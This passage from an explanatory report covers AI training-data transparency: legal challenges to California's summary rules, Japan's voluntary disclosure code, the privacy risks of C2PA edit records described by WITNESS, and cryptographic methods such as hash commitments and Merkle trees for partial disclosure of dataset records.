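The trade-secret argument looks weak against summaries as companies now write them. xAI has published EU summaries for some of its Grok models, including Grok 4.5, even though the EU template covers much of the same ground as California's 12 topics. But the companies may have protected their secrets by being vague, and the argument would be stronger if California required detail. Forrest's question matters for that reason, since the 12 topics are open-ended. The free-speech argument doesn't depend on secrecy, because a company can object to compelled speech that reveals no secrets.

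The court could also treat some of the topics differently from others. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that, in another November ruling, the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy but paused the rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. That law is quite different, so the ruling is only weak evidence of how the court would rule here.

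### Japan's answers on request

A public summary is usually too general to answer a rights holder's question. On 25 August 2026, Japan published a non-binding code that lets people put more specific questions to the developer. *AI's Black Box Has Entered the Chain of Title* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two ways to do this. A rights holder preparing legal action can give the web address where a work appeared and ask whether the developer trained on material from that address. Someone who generates a result and then finds an existing work that closely resembles it can ask a similar question.

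Companies that accept the code also publish an overview of their model's design, training methods, types of data and collection practices. They can depart from a principle if they explain why. The code covers foreign companies that offer generative AI in Japan.

Answering single questions reveals less to competitors than publishing a full list of sources. The European Commission recommends that EU providers do something similar for websites missing from their summaries, which is also voluntary. But an honest answer may provide evidence for a lawsuit. Brinsa expects the companies with the cleanest data to be the most willing to join, so the code may end up documenting the developers that rights holders have the fewest questions about. Business customers could change this by asking suppliers why they haven't joined.

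### When a record exposes a person

*C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, a 2026 report by the human rights group WITNESS, describes how signed edit histories could identify people who need to stay anonymous. One of its seven scenarios, quoted by Masnick (2026), is about a documentary filmmaker whose editing software supports C2PA. She enters her name, email address and country when she installs it. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the option to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She later films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation, but the file still contains her name.

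The scenario is invented, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But it requires only a bad default setting, not an attack or a fault in C2PA's cryptography. The signature makes the exposure worse because it gives anyone who obtains the file strong evidence of whose account produced it.

Removing writers' names from the records may not hide who they are. WITNESS warns that someone could combine places, times and device identifiers from many published files to work out who made them. Suppose Ben publishes his records with a code number in place of each writer's name, and an agency has 10,000 writers who could have worked for him. If one in 100 lives in Ana's town and one in 100 uses her model of laptop, and the two are unrelated, only about one writer will match both, so those two fields together would identify her almost as well as her name.

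Governments could also make such exposure compulsory. The report points out that, without any change to C2PA's specifications, a state could require journalists to register their identity before their work could carry verified credentials. Mahsa Alimardani said at the launch that "authenticity infrastructure cannot become surveillance infrastructure," according to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026).

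Before the report, C2PA had already set up its main answer to this kind of criticism, a task force on threats and harms that WITNESS helped to lead. According to WITNESS (2022), the task force assessed the specifications for possible misuse and looked for ways to prevent or reduce it. C2PA says the task force considered privacy and human rights, with particular attention to users such as citizen journalists and human rights defenders. However, an assessment of the specifications can't control the default settings in someone else's software or stop a government from adding requirements.

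World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that some users want to attach their identity to their work so that they can assert their rights over it. A ban on names would harm these users. It would be safer to leave out a person's name unless they choose to add it, and to explain at that point who will be able to read it.

### Between secrecy and full publication

Ben can prove that a record existed without showing it. On the day he releases his chat model, he publishes the hash

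h = H(record, r),

where r is a long random number that he keeps secret. If someone later accuses him of inventing the record after a complaint, he can reveal the record and r, and anyone can recompute h. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a competitor who suspected that the record contained little more than a model's name could hash every likely name and look for a match. The method doesn't force Ben to reveal the record, however.

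He can also reveal part of a record. To do this, he hashes each field with its own random number, then combines the field hashes into one hash per example. He pairs up the 1,000 example hashes, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, which he signs. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove what he recorded about example 734, he needs to supply only that record and one neighbouring hash from each of the ten levels. At 32 bytes each, the ten hashes take up 320 bytes. A billion examples would require 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

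Suppose a customer wants to know which model wrote example 734, but Ana doesn't want her name in the answer. Ben reveals the model's name and replaces the field "checked by" with its hash. The customer can still verify the signature and see that Ben has withheld a field. This matters because if Ben could delete fields without a trace, he could present an AI-edited example as purely human work.

Another possibility is to show the full record only to an auditor. Ben could let one read every prompt and contract, then publish the auditor's finding that all 300 AI-generated examples came from a single model whose licence allows training on its output. Regulators already have some access of this kind. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026. The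 Office does not plan to check individual works, though, so it won't replace a rights holder's own inquiry. A private auditor's findings also cover only the questions the auditor thought to ask. If researchers later discovered a new kind of hidden trait, Ben's customers couldn't look for it without the prompts.

Full openness is easiest for a small model with few sources and no valuable secrets. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) presents Apache Sourcelume, an open-source project with a shared format for such records and a registry that stores them. One type of record describes a dataset's origin, licence and chain of custody. Another describes a model's training, links to the dataset records and gives the number and share of tokens from each dataset. The project has published a sample that lets people watch a tiny model's record being made. If Ben used the format,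 anyone could follow the link from his chat model to the record of his example set and compare the two.

Sourcelume lets programs find and compare statements, such as licence claims, that would otherwise be scattered through papers and PDF files, but it doesn't check whether they are true. Each training record can also include a disclosure status of `complete`, `partial` or `undisclosed`. A large developer that chose `undisclosed` would reveal nothing about its data, but readers would know that it had declined to answer, which they can't tell from a missing record.
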